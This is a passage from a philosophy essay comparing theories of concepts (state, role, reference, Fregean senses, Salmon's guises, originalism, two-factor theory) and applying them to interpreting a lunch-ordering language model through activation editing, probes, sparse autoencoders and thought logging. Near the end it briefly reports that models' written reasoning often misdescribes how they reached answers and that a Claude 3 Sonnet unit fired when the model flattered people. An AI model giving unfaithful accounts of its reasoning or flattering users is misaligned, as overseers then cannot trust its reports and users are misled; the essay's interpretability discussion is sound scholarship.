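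2. Cara therefore believes that ramen is expensive and that ramen is not expensive, which is a contradiction.
3. A rational person who understands a contradiction and thinks it over does not believe both halves of it.
4. Therefore, Cara is not rational.

The conclusion is false. Cara couldn't find a mistake just by thinking about her two beliefs; she would have to look at the menu. A defender of the account has to say either that Cara has two concepts after all or that a rational person can believe a contradiction without noticing.

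The account also makes it harder to explain what Cara does. Suppose she gives Ben $30 to buy the food Alice loves, and gives Dev $15 to buy the cheapest dish on the menu. Both come back with ramen. We would normally say she gave Ben $30 because she wanted him to buy the food Alice loves and believed that food was expensive. But if her wishes and beliefs contain only ramen, her belief that the cheapest dish is not expensive is also a belief about ramen. We could equally combine that belief with her wish about Ben and predict that she would give him $15.

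Margolis and Laurence repeat an example of Block's in which two thoughts about the same person lead to different behaviour. If Block thinks "I am in danger of being run over", he jumps. If he thinks "Ned Block is in danger of being run over", he may stay where he is, because he may believe that he is Napoleon. Thoughts about different people can also lead to the same behaviour. When Smith thinks "I am in danger of being run over", she jumps too, although her thought is about Smith.

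### No food, two foods, and a change on Friday

If Alice loves no food, the simplest version of the account leaves Cara without a concept of the food Alice loves, although she can still wonder what food Alice loves. The weaker version, which says only that concepts are the same when their referents are, has trouble with concepts that have no referent. Suppose Alice loves no drink either. If "the food Alice loves" and "the drink Alice loves" are the same concept because neither has a referent, then wondering what food Alice loves is the same as wondering what drink she loves. If neither is a concept, Cara again has no concept to use when she wonders about the food or the drink.

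Suppose instead that Alice loves ramen and pizza equally. We could say that Cara's concept is one of them, but we have no reason to choose one over the other. We could say that it is both, but Cara thinks Alice loves only one food. Or we could say that it is neither, which brings back the problem of a concept with no referent.

Suppose that Alice loves only ramen through Thursday and switches to pizza on Friday without telling anyone. On both days, Cara believes that the food Alice loves is ramen. This is an ordinary belief that is true on Thursday and false on Friday, although nothing about her thinking changes overnight. If her concept of the food Alice loves were the food itself, she would believe on Thursday that ramen is ramen, which is trivial, and on Friday that pizza is ramen, which is absurd.

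We have already asked how a dish still in the kitchen could make an arm move. If Alice loves no food, there is no dish, but Cara may still take out her wallet, so something in her head must be moving her hand.

A defender of the sober version can agree, because she can say that a concept is a mental representation and that its referent only determines which concept it is. Margolis and Laurence describe such representations as having meanings as well as the physical properties that make them causes. Engineers design a computer's physical operations to fit what its symbols mean, and something similar may be true of a brain. The referent can then help explain what happens next. Cara's plan to please Alice works because Ben brings back ramen. But the referent can't explain why Cara gave Ben $30, since she gave Dev $15 for the same dish.

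### Does the intension do better?

For a phrase like this one, we already had reasons to identify the concept with the condition rather than the food. The phrase's intension is the rule that gives a food or nothing in each possible situation. If we identify the concept with that rule, Cara doesn't contradict herself, and she keeps her concept when Alice switches to pizza or stops loving any food.

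But some pairs of descriptions pick out the same thing in every possible situation. "The dish that costs $11" and "the dish whose price in dollars is the fifth prime number" do this because the first five primes are 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11. Cara may know that ramen costs $11 without knowing that its price is the fifth prime. "The largest prime number" and "the largest even number" also have the same intension, since neither picks out anything in any situation, but it is harder to prove that there is no largest prime than that there is no largest even number.

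People may act differently on two equivalent descriptions even when they could easily see that they are equivalent. Margolis and Laurence cite a 1982 study in which American doctors considered whether to recommend an operation. Some read that 66% of patients died within five years, and others that 34% were still alive after five years. These statements are true in exactly the same situations, but doctors who read about survival were far more likely to recommend the operation. Unlike Cara, the doctors needed only to subtract from 100 to see the equivalence, so the study is weaker evidence that rational people can treat equivalent thoughts differently. But it does show that an intension isn't enough to explain what people do.

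We could fix the example of the prime number by counting the parts of a description as well as the final rule, since "fifth" and "prime" occur in only one of the two descriptions. But this won't work for words that have no parts. In *A Millian Heir Rejects the Wages of Sinn* (1990), the philosopher Nathan Salmon describes a foreigner, Sasha, who learns the words "ketchup" and "catsup" by eating the sauce and reading the labels on the bottles. He happens to see people eat catsup on their eggs at breakfast and ketchup on their hamburgers at lunch. He concludes that these are two sauces with a similar taste, and that ketchup is a sandwich condiment but catsup is not. The two words pick out the same sauce in every possible situation, so, as with Cara, intensions can't distinguish his two concepts.

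### Guises

Salmon uses Sasha to defend the view that a name contributes only its referent to what a sentence says. The usual argument against this view is that "Orwell is Blair" can be news to someone while "Orwell is Orwell" can't, so the two names must contribute different things. By the same reasoning, "catsup" and "ketchup" would have to differ in what they contribute, because "catsup is ketchup" would be news to Sasha. But the two words are perfect synonyms. Salmon concludes that the reasoning is mistaken and that Sasha would learn a fact about English words.

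This leaves the question of how Sasha can be rational. Salmon's answer is that people always believe something under a guise, a way of taking what they believe. In *Illogical Belief* (Salmon, 1989), he writes BEL(A, p, x) for the relation in which a person A agrees to a proposition p when taking it under the guise x. Ordinary belief is then defined as follows:

A believes p if and only if, for some guise x through which A is familiar with p, BEL(A, p, x).

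A person *withholds* belief from a proposition if there is some guise, or way of taking the proposition, through which they are familiar with it but don't agree to it. Someone can therefore believe a proposition and withhold belief from it at the same time. For example, Sasha agrees to the proposition that ketchup is a sandwich condiment when he takes it in the way "Ketchup is a sandwich condiment" presents it, but disagrees when he takes it in the way "Catsup is a sandwich condiment" presents it. He is not irrational, because he has conflicting attitudes only under different guises.

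Salmon's view would not make Cara contradict herself about the food Alice loves, because it concerns names and other simple terms. He thinks a compound phrase usually contributes something complex, built from what its parts contribute. A philosopher who identifies the whole concept with ramen would have to extend guises to descriptions. Cara would then believe, under one guise, that ramen is expensive and, under another, that it is not.

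Identifying the concept with the thing thought about makes many ordinary reports of belief false. We would ordinarily say that Lois Lane, in the comics, doesn't believe that the reporter Clark Kent is Superman. On Salmon's view she does believe it, because it is the same proposition as that Superman is Superman. She also believes, on this view, that Superman is not Superman. Salmon gives three reasons why we wouldn't describe her beliefs this way. We may confuse what she believes with which sentences she knows to be true. When she denies that Clark Kent is Superman, we tend to infer that she doesn't believe the proposition in any way. And we use reports of belief to convey how someone takes a proposition, although Salmon thinks this is not part of their literal meaning.

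Salmon also gives up a plausible rule about reasoning. Suppose someone believes p, sees that q follows trivially from p, and considers whether q is true. We would expect her to accept q or stop believing p. Salmon thinks she can do neither when she takes the same proposition in more than one way.

A more serious problem for a theory of concepts is that much of the explanation now depends on guises. Sasha leaves the ketchup off his eggs because of the guise under which he thinks of it. Salmon says little about what guises are, and admits that his description is too vague to be a full theory. He allows that two people with identical brains could take different objects in the same way, which suggests that a guise need not determine its object. Salmon is mainly concerned with the content of sentences, and for that purpose he may be right to leave guises out. But if a concept is supposed to explain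 why someone acts as she does, the guise seems more like the concept than the ketchup does, and the ketchup seems to be what the concept is about.

### Two symbols for one thing

Fodor says that the thinker has two mental symbols with the same referent but different forms. Margolis and Laurence compare this difference in form to spelling and call it "mental orthography". A symbol can have any form, as long as the brain can recognise it when it occurs again. Sasha has one symbol for ketchup and another for catsup, and he doesn't know that they refer to the same sauce.

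Margolis and Laurence give an example in which the roles of two symbols are not enough to tell them apart. At a party, Bob hears people talk about a Noam Chomsky who writes about politics. Later he hears about a Noam Chomsky who writes about linguistics, and assumes that this is someone else. He soon forgets the details and remembers only two famous writers with the same name. He draws the same inferences about each, and they are the same man. Yet Bob can think that one Chomsky is not the other, so he must have two representations that he can keep apart.

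Form is much less useful for comparing people. Suppose Anne has one symbol for Chomsky and, like Bob, remembers only that he is a famous writer. The philosopher Murat Aydede asks which of Bob's two symbols is the same as hers. There seems to be no answer, because the form of a symbol in someone's head is as arbitrary as the number on a file. The activation vectors of different networks raised the same problem.

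Margolis and Laurence think this may be the right result for Anne and Bob, but they describe a harder case. Suppose Bob connects one symbol with the name "George Orwell" and another with "Eric Blair", while Anne has only one symbol, which she connects with "George Orwell". We would like to say that hers matches Bob's Orwell symbol. Fodor can't say this if he compares only form and referent, because both of Bob's symbols have the right referent and nobody can compare their forms with Anne's. Margolis and Laurence suggest that he use the symbols' roles to explain why Anne and Bob think alike, while denying that these roles determine which concepts they have. They call the remaining disagreement with Block "little more than a bookkeeping issue".

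Our example is easier because "the food Alice loves" has parts. Cara and Dev each build it from symbols for Alice, loving and food, and build "the cheapest dish on the menu" from other symbols. We can match Cara's symbols to Dev's by what they refer to, and then compare how each person combines them. This distinguishes Cara's two concepts and lets Dev share both. But if Dev knew Alice under two names without realising it, the problem would return for his two symbols for Alice.

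### Concepts with a history

The philosophers Mark Sainsbury and Michael Tye distinguish simple concepts by their origins. On their view, originalism, a concept begins when someone first uses it and spreads as others acquire it from its users, much as names do. It is an abstract object, but unlike a number, it begins and can end. Eric Blair's parents named him in 1903, and he chose the name "George Orwell" about thirty years later, so a reader can have two concepts of him with different origins.

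Originalism handles changes of referent well. In the twelfth century, "meat" applied to any kind of food. Sainsbury and Tye hold that people still have the same concept, although it now applies to far fewer things. A concept also doesn't seem to need a referent to have an origin. Nineteenth-century astronomers shared a concept of Vulcan, a planet that some of them thought orbited close to the Sun, and that concept has a history even though the planet doesn't exist.

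One of the less attractive consequences is that two people can think about the same particles without sharing a concept. Murray Gell-Mann and George Zweig independently proposed the particles that physicists now call quarks, which Zweig called aces. Sainsbury and Tye count three concepts here: Gell-Mann's, Zweig's, and one that began when the other two merged, so the two men didn't share a concept at first.

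Some Frege cases involve only one origin. In Marshal Zeringue's blog post *R. M. Sainsbury & Michael Tye's "Seven Puzzles of Thought"* (2012), Sainsbury and Tye discuss a case from Kripke. Peter hears Paderewski play and thinks that he is a talented pianist. He later sees Paderewski at a political rally, takes him for another man with the same name, and concludes that he has no musical talent, because Peter has a low opinion of politicians' musical abilities. Sainsbury and Tye say that Peter uses the same concept both times and thinks contradictory thoughts, though he may be rational. If so, a rational thinker's contradictory thoughts don't show that he has two concepts, and originalism does no better here than the view that Peter's concept is Paderewski himself, whereas Fodor could give Peter two symbols.

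Hedger, in *Sainsbury and Tye Fail to Solve Frege's Puzzle*, argues that originalism doesn't explain why a reader can learn more from "Orwell is Blair" than from "Orwell is Orwell". The difficulty seems to be that the reader may know nothing about where her concepts came from. Their histories could explain how she came to have two representations, but "Orwell is Blair" is informative to her because she hasn't connected the two.

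Changes of referent also cause trouble when we report what people believed. If a twelfth-century cook believed that onions were food, an originalist could report that she believed that onions were meat. The report would use her own concept, but it would mislead anyone who heard it today. Sainsbury and Tye tried to solve this problem by requiring more of a truthful report, but Zarepour and Mousavian (2018) argue that their solution fails.

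### Senses

Frege's solution was to put a sense between the word and its referent. A sense is an abstract object that presents the referent in a particular way and doesn't depend on anyone's mind. "The food Alice loves" and "the cheapest dish on the menu" have different senses. The first phrase still has its sense if Alice loves no food, and it can keep that sense if she switches to pizza, even though its referent changes. Cara and Dev can both grasp the sense, whatever probabilities they assign. Senses therefore seem to have most of the properties we wanted concepts to have, but not the ability to make Cara's hand move.

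Frege thought that mental representations couldn't play this role, because each person has her own and nobody can bring two people's ideas into one mind to compare them. Margolis and Laurence reply that he confused types with tokens. Two people can have separate tokens of the same type of representation, just as the same word can be printed twice. They can communicate as long as their representations reliably match, even if they aren't certain that they do.

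Peacocke has two further objections to replacing senses with mental representations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that he considers mental representations too fine-grained for philosophical purposes, because different people may represent the same concept differently. His other objection is that there may be concepts nobody will ever acquire, perhaps because the Sun will destroy human life first, but there can't be mental representations that are in nobody's mind.

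Margolis and Laurence answer the first objection by sorting representations by meaning, so that the English "cat" and the French "chat" count as the same despite their different spellings. They answer the second objection by saying that a type of representation can exist without any tokens, like a sentence that nobody has ever uttered. This brings the two views closer, because types are abstract too. The remaining difference is that types have tokens in people's heads, and these tokens can cause behaviour.

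Margolis and Laurence then object that nobody has explained what it is to grasp a sense. It can't be a causal relation, because abstract objects have no effects. A defender can reply with Peacocke's own theory, which distinguishes concepts by what a thinker has to do to possess them. Grasping the sense of "and" might just be finding certain inferences compelling. This is a fact about the thinker and requires no contact with an abstract object, just as a room can be 20 degrees without contact with the number 20. The drawback is that the sense then only classifies Cara's mental state, and only the state has effects. Peacocke can accept this, since he agrees that possessing a concept must involve a mental representation and denies only that the representation is the concept.

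The other argument, from Fodor, is that senses may raise the same problem they were supposed to solve. We can think of the number two as the only even prime, as the sum of one and one, or as Tim's favourite number. If senses are also outside our minds, it is not clear why we couldn't think of one sense in several ways without noticing that it is the same sense. Frege needs senses that people can grasp in only one way, and Fodor complains that Frege gives no reason to think there are any. Peacocke's theory suggests a reason, since on his view grasping a sense is meeting one particular condition.

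Sasha's case is a good test of this reply. If "ketchup" and "catsup" have the same sense, he has grasped that sense twice without noticing. If they have different senses for him, the difference is hard to explain, because he learned each word in much the same way as other people learn at least one of them.

Salmon's ignorance of trees creates a similar problem for Frege. Salmon says he can't tell elms from beeches and knows no difference between them except their names, yet he knows that elm wood is not beech wood. If the sense of each word is the way he thinks of the tree, then both words have the same sense for him, and he should find it trivial that they name the same tree. Including each name in its sense would make the two senses different, but then a German who knows elms well and calls them "Ulmen" could not think of them under the sense that "elm" has for Salmon.

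## Choosing an account for a given question, and combining them

A company uses a language model to order its lunches. The model has processed a statement that Alice loves ramen. An engineer has to tell colleagues what the model's concept "the food Alice loves" is. She could give them a vector, a table of probabilities or the word "ramen". The right answer depends on what each colleague wants to find out.

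### Changing, comparing and checking

Suppose a colleague plans to change some activations and asks what the model will order afterwards. He needs the state account, because he has to know which numbers to change. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) describes an experiment of this kind by Meng and colleagues. They gave a model the words "The Eiffel Tower is in" and corrupted the activations for the tower's name, so that the model no longer answered "Paris". Then they restored the original activations in different layers to see which layers brought the answer back. Restoring a middle layer had the largest effect, apart from restoring the last token in the final layers. By retraining that middle layer, researchers could make the model answer "Rome" and advise people to fly to Rome to see the tower.

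But the edited model did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". The method also seems sensitive to particular words, since models handle "cheese" and "fromage" quite separately. If the engineer had said she changed the model's concept of the Eiffel Tower, her colleague would have expected the edit to work in both directions. She would mislead him less by naming the layer she changed and the prompts she tested.

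Another colleague wants to replace the model with a cheaper one and asks whether the two reason alike. He needs the role account, and the two models' vectors are irrelevant. The engineer could give both models the same histories of Alice's orders and compare the probabilities they assign and the dishes they choose. Block classifies thoughts by role when he says that two people who each believe "I am Napoleon" have the same delusion, although each belief is about a different person. He also imagines a teenager on Earth and her double on Twin Earth who adore two different but indistinguishable Michael Jacksons, have the same fantasies, and buy tickets in the same way.

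A concept's computational role isn't always the best guide to what someone will do. Block supposes that people avoid wide open spaces however they describe them. To predict which way Fred will walk, we then need to know that one route crosses an open space, but not whether he thinks of that space as "Copley Square" or just as "that".

If someone asks whether the model is *right* about Alice, the engineer needs the reference account. As with Cara and her duplicate, nothing inside the model answers the question, so the engineer has to find out which Alice the model's belief is about and what she loves.

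Experiments can still show where a mistake came from. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) gives the example of a model that continues a sentence with a plural verb when the subject is singular. A probe may show that the model's activations encoded the subject as plural. If changing those activations to encode "singular" makes the model produce a singular verb, the wrong encoding probably caused the error. But Millière and Buckner point out that probes and interventions do not by themselves make the encoding wrong. To explain what does, we need a theory of what the activations are supposed to track, such as teleosemantics.

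Suppose Cara says Alice loves ramen and a man from accounting says she loves pizza. If there are two Alices in the building, they may be talking about different people and both be right. So the engineer should start with reference here too, but a shared referent may not be enough to show that two people share a concept. Khalidi (2023), in *Cognitive Ontology*, imagines someone who learned the word "apple" in the usual way but thinks that apples are brown and starchy and grow underground, and can't tell them from potatoes. On a strict reference account, he has the concept "apple" and disagrees with us about apples. Khalidi thinks we would ordinarily hesitate to say that he has the concept.

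Developmental psychologists similarly say that preschoolers have the concept "animal" although they know little about animals. But research on the word "alive" suggests that preschoolers use it for a concept that doesn't separate being alive from being animate, active or real. A preschooler and a biologist who argue about whether the wind is alive may therefore not disagree. We decide most cases of this kind by reference, but when someone's beliefs are very strange, we also look at computational role.

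### Does the model think that Alice loves ramen?

Finding the concepts in a thought doesn't answer this question, which is about the whole thought. Chalmers distinguishes *conceptual* interpretability, the attempt to find out which concepts a system is using, from *propositional* interpretability, the attempt to find out its propositional attitudes. A propositional attitude is a state, such as a belief, a desire or a degree of confidence, directed at a proposition, such as "Alice loves ramen".

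He gives two reasons for wanting the second kind. First, we can know which concepts are active without knowing the proposition. "Kill" and "humans" might both be active in a system that represents "Kill humans" or in one that represents "Don't kill humans". Second, even if we know the proposition, we may not know the attitude. A system that represents a group of people as unsuccessful might believe that they are, suppose it for the sake of argument, or have it as a goal. In our example, the concepts "Alice", "loves" and "ramen" could all be active when the model reads that Alice loves ramen, when it wonders whether she does, and when someone asks it to persuade her to love ramen.

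Chalmers's central challenge to researchers is *thought logging*, which means building a system that lists a model's attitudes as they occur. A log for the lunch order might look like this:

- Goal: Alice gets the food she loves.
- Judgment (probability 0.98): Alice loves ramen.
- Goal: order ramen for Alice.

The idea goes back to the philosopher David Lewis, who in 1974 imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl and having to work out his beliefs, desires and meanings from them. Nobody knows that much about a person, but researchers can know nearly all the computational facts about a network. A complete log of its attitudes would still be impossible, because anyone who believes that Alice loves ramen arguably also believes that she loves ramen *or* that the Moon is made of cheese, and so on without end. Chalmers suggests logging only the active attitudes or the most important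 ones.

The methods he reviewed in January 2025 fell short of this. One is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation vector as a much longer list of numbers, almost all of them zero, from which it can recover the original. In 2024, Anthropic researchers applied one with 34 million units to Claude 3 Sonnet. Only about 100 units were active at a time, and just under half of the units seemed interpretable, although Claude itself interpreted them. One unit responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers amplified it, Claude kept talking about the bridge.

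A list of the active units would be roughly a log of concepts. We couldn't turn it into a log of thoughts by giving each proposition its own unit, because there are far too many propositions, just as there were too many pairs of a person and a food to give each pair its own vector.

Feng and colleagues came closer in 2024 by building on the work on binding described earlier. They trained one probe to find names such as "Greg" in a model's activations, and another to find countries such as "Italy". A third probe identified which name and country the model had bound together, giving a proposition such as LivesIn(Greg, Italy). The same approach might give us Loves(Alice, ramen) without a new probe for each pair. But researchers have to choose the type of proposition in advance, and they can't tell from the output whether the model believes the proposition or wants it to be true.

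Models that reason in writing before they answer state goals and probabilities, but their written reasoning leaves a lot out and is often an inaccurate account of how they reached the answer. When a model reports that "lightning" has been injected into its activations, it names a concept and makes no claim about lightning.

Belief is also hard to measure. Millière and Buckner describe how Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes trained to tell true statements from false ones. The probes did worse than chance on negations of the same statements. They may have learned to detect something like a simple positive sentence from Wikipedia.

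Degrees of belief are harder still. Suppose that after "The food Alice loves is", the model gives "ramen" a probability of 0.60, "noodles" 0.25 and "a" 0.15. Its confidence that Alice loves ramen could be well above 0.60, because "noodles" may be another way to say this and "a" could begin "a Japanese soup". It could also be below 0.60 if the model is predicting a text it takes to be false. Keeling and Street call the step from word probabilities to confidence in propositions the "bridging problem". They think the alternatives are unreliable too, because a model's stated confidence depends partly on random sampling, and the consistency of its answers depends on settings the user controls.

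Some philosophers object that a model can't believe anything unless it has a mind, so Chalmers looks for *generalised* propositional attitudes, which don't require one. For example, a thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have 70 degrees as its goal. The lunch model might have attitudes in this sense, and they would help explain its orders whether or not it has beliefs in the full sense.

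The Twin Earth problem also applies here, because a log based only on the model's internal states can't show which Alice its thoughts are about. Chalmers suggests also giving the interpreter facts about the environment, or using a description instead of a name. We could log "the clear liquid around here" instead of "water" and "the person this user calls Alice" instead of "Alice". We could then use the log to explain the order, but we would still have to find the person to check whether the judgment in the log is true.

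So this question needs all three accounts. The engineer has to find the active states, use their role to work out whether they amount to a belief or a goal, and use their connections to the world to work out what it is about. Many theories of content now combine roles with these connections, because connections work well for perception but less well than roles for abstract concepts such as "addition".

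### Role and reference together

The most direct combination is the two-factor theory, which has an internal factor (role) and an external factor (reference and truth). Block supports it with the sentence "I am ill". When two people say this, both follow the rule that "I" refers to the speaker, but each refers to a different person.

Fodor and Lepore ask why something with the role of "water" couldn't refer to a number. Block replies that the two-factor theory places no restriction on which roles can go with which truth conditions. He adds that anyone who accepts that sentences have both a role and truth conditions should find the question meaningful, whether or not they regard the two as factors of meaning. This is a good defence against the charge that the theory created the problem, but it leaves the problem unsolved.

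A solution begins with the idea that narrow content is a function from a thinker's surroundings to what she is thinking about. For example, the role of "I" makes the word refer to Cara when Cara speaks and to Dev when Dev speaks, and it could not make the word refer to a number in either case. In Block's 1986 article, the part of the role that fixes the referent in this way belongs to the larger role that explains behaviour, so the internal factor limits what the external factor can be.

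This works well for "the food Alice loves". Cara is prepared to infer "Alice loves ramen" from "The food Alice loves is ramen", and that inference reliably leads from truth to truth only if the phrase refers to the food Alice loves. Once "Alice", "loves" and "food" have their referents, the phrase can't easily keep its role and refer to something else. The role of the name "Alice" does much less to determine its referent, since two people can reason in the same way about two different Alices. We still need something like a chain of communication to settle which Alice the name refers to.

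Khalidi objects instead that the theory gives no rule for which factor takes precedence when they conflict. The man who confuses apples with potatoes has a concept with roughly the role of "potato" and a history that connects it to apples. A two-factor theorist can describe both facts, but she has no single answer to which concept the man has. She also has to give up a single standard for when two people share a concept, because Cara and Dev share one factor and only approximately share the other.

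Khalidi would treat history and abilities as jointly determining one concept instead of as two components. We would then weigh them against each other, much as biologists weigh ancestry and present traits when they classify species. He accepts that this weighing has no fixed rule and that in borderline cases there may be no fact about whether someone has the concept.

### Concepts that plug in at both ends

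In *Concepts as plug & play devices*, Shea (2022) takes up a different problem, which is how a concept gives a thinker access to so much information. Shea begins with the place cells in a rat's brain, each of which is active when the rat is in a particular location. With experience, cells for nearby locations become connected. The brain can temporarily disconnect these cells from the senses and movement, run through possible routes, and then reconnect them to follow the shortest one.

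In one series of experiments, people had to predict when water would spill from a tilted glass. Those who reasoned about it usually got it wrong, but those who imagined tilting the glass got it right. Their knowledge was stored in systems for perception and movement, and they could use it only by running a simulation. Shea thinks concepts let people do something similar with almost any kind of information. Shea's example is someone at a market who imagines sea bass with squash, dislikes the idea, and tries fennel instead.

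On this view, a concept is a label that connects the structure of a thought to special-purpose systems. In a thought, labels combine freely whatever they are about. The special-purpose systems store what things look like, how they taste and what one can do with them. This fits our earlier discussion of the pet fish, since the labels "pet" and "fish" combine by a simple rule, while the information each one calls up can change with the combination. "Apple", for instance, calls up different information in "apple tree" than in "apple crumble".

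Shea acknowledges that this doesn't explain why people imagine different scenes for "dog bites man" and "man bites dog", which contain the same three labels. The tensor products we used for Alice and Ben keep the vector for "dog" the same in both roles, which makes "dog" easy to recover from the combination but doesn't explain why people imagine a different dog in each scene. Shea tentatively suggests that the stored information about dogs includes a dimension for whether the dog is acting or being acted on.

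Shea stipulates that only components of conscious, deliberate thought count as concepts. This is a reasonable way to define the topic for people, but it makes the word hard to apply to the lunch model, because the engineer would first have to decide whether the model has conscious thoughts. The proposal also explains only how people use concepts, so a separate theory is needed to explain what makes the label "ramen" refer to ramen.

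### Functions with a gloss

The philosopher Frances Egan gives reference a much smaller role. On her view, the essential part of a computational explanation is the mathematical function the system computes. Theorists add a description of what the system represents in everyday terms as a gloss, to connect the mathematics to the task that interests them.

In our worked example, the essential fact would be that the network multiplies the table M by (1, 0). The gloss is that (1, 0) stands for Alice and the result stands for the food she loves. If the same network were used to track chess players and their favourite openings, its mathematics would be the same, but researchers would choose a different gloss.

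This suits the engineer when she wants to compare two models or predict the effect of a change. She also doesn't have to find the one correct content for a vector, which proved difficult for toads as well as networks. But it weakens the idea of a mistake. If M contains pizza where it should contain ramen, the network still multiplies correctly, so it is wrong about Alice only relative to the gloss. This won't satisfy someone who thinks the model is wrong about Alice regardless of what researchers are interested in.

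### Different levels, or no concepts at all

Khalidi argues that some theories of concepts compete less than they seem to, because they belong to different levels of explanation. He uses vision scientist David Marr's three levels. The *computational* level concerns what a system does and why, the *algorithmic* level the procedure it uses, and the *implementational* level the physical parts that carry out the procedure.

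Khalidi thinks that psychologists who study prototypes and psychologists who think concepts are embedded in theories are studying different things. He assigns prototypes to the algorithmic level and theories to the computational level. Prototype researchers usually test quick judgments, and the typicality effects they find suggest a procedure that adds up typical features. Psychologists who favor theories give people more time. Frank Keil, for example, told children about a raccoon that someone had shaved, dyed black with a white stripe and fitted with a sac of smelly liquid. Most of the younger children said it was now a skunk, and most of the older ones said it was still a raccoon.

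Joe McCaffrey, in *Concepts: Pluralism, Etiology, and Neural Implementation*, objects to using Marr's levels in this way. Some neuroscientists think activity in motor areas is part of understanding the verb "kick". For that to be true, McCaffrey says, the activity would need the right computational properties, such as occurring whether someone sees a horse kick or a person kick. He thinks any successful theory of concepts could be described at all three levels. If he is right, a difference in level doesn't show that two theories are about different things.

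The same question arises for our three accounts. We could say that the state account describes the implementation, the role account the algorithm, and the reference account what the system is for. This would explain why each account is useful, but it wouldn't tell us whether Cara and Dev share a concept. Khalidi settles that by reserving the word "concept" for the kind studied at the computational level and individuating it partly by its history. The drawback is that the prototype an adult uses to recognise a living thing at a glance no longer counts as her concept "alive".

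Edouard Machery goes further in *Doing without Concepts* (2009), arguing that psychology would do better without the notion of a concept. As McCaffrey summarises the argument, psychologists use "concept" for several kinds of representation, including prototypes, theories and memories of particular examples. People use these for different purposes, and different kinds can lead to conflicting judgments about the same thing.

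The engineer could easily follow this advice. She could tell one colleague about a vector, another about probabilities and a third about ramen, and never use the word "concept". But she would lose a convenient way to say that they belong together. Suppose a child's first impression of Keil's animal is that it is a skunk, and she decides after some thought that it is a raccoon. The child seems to have changed her mind about what the animal is. If the two judgments used unrelated representations, we would have to explain why the second corrects the first. A psychologist who gives up concepts can say that both representations are about skunks, but she is then using reference to explain what the shared concept used to explain.

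### Scoring the accounts

The table shows how the three accounts and the two-factor theory do on the six tests. In one version of the reference account, the concept is the food itself, and in the other it is the condition of being the one food Alice loves.

| Test | State account | Role account | Reference account | Two-factor theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing between thinkers | Fails: vectors differ between heads | Partly: roles are similar, rarely identical | Passes: same Alice, same food | Partly: same referent, similar roles |
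| Error | Fails: a vector alone isn't true or false | Partly: predictions can fail | Passes: Alice's tastes settle it | Passes, if reference takes precedence |
| Composition from parts | Partly: networks bind, but no vector for the phrase found | Partly: tests combine, single probabilities don't | Passes for the condition: replace Alice with Ben | Partly: conditions combine more easily than roles |
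| Explanation of behaviour | Passes: states cause actions | Passes: 0.80 asks, 0.98 orders | Fails: same dish, different actions | Passes, through role |
| Frege cases | Passes within one head: two states | Mostly passes: Bob's two Chomskys are hard | Food fails; condition passes for most descriptions | Mostly passes, through role |
| Concepts that pick out nothing | Passes: the state can exist anyway | Passes: the inferences remain | Food fails; condition passes | Passes: role without a referent |

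The two-factor theory fails none of the tests, but this is partly because its defenders can use whichever factor suits the test. In a Frege case, they say that Dev has two concepts because the roles differ. When Cara and Dev disagree, they say that the two share a concept although their roles differ. They should say in advance which factor they will use to count concepts.

### Signs that a writer has changed accounts

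Writers also switch accounts without noticing. An easy check is to replace "concept" with "vector", "pattern of inference" or "food" and see whether each sentence still makes sense. "The model's concept of the food Alice loves is in layer 17, and it is ramen" fails the check because a vector can't be ramen and ramen can't be in layer 17.

Claims that a model shares a concept with people often involve an unstated switch from one account to another. A researcher might find a vector for "ramen" and conclude that the model has our concept of ramen. The vector is evidence about a state, but people don't have that state, so her conclusion must be about a role or a referent and needs separate evidence. She makes the same switch if she finds the vector and then calls the concept inaccurate.

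Another sign is that the verbs get stronger as the text goes on. A unit first "responds to" sentences about Alice and ramen, then "represents" the food Alice loves, and by the conclusion the model "thinks" that Alice loves ramen. To justify these steps, an experimenter has to show that the model uses the information, that the unit has the function of tracking Alice's food, and that the model takes the proposition to be true.

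Labels can cause the same problem. The sparse autoencoder for Claude 3 Sonnet had a unit that researchers labelled "sycophancy" because it was active when the model flattered people. Chalmers points out that someone can be sycophantic without thinking about sycophancy, or even having the concept. The label describes what the model was doing, so it names the researchers' concept. Showing that it also names one of Claude's would take further evidence.
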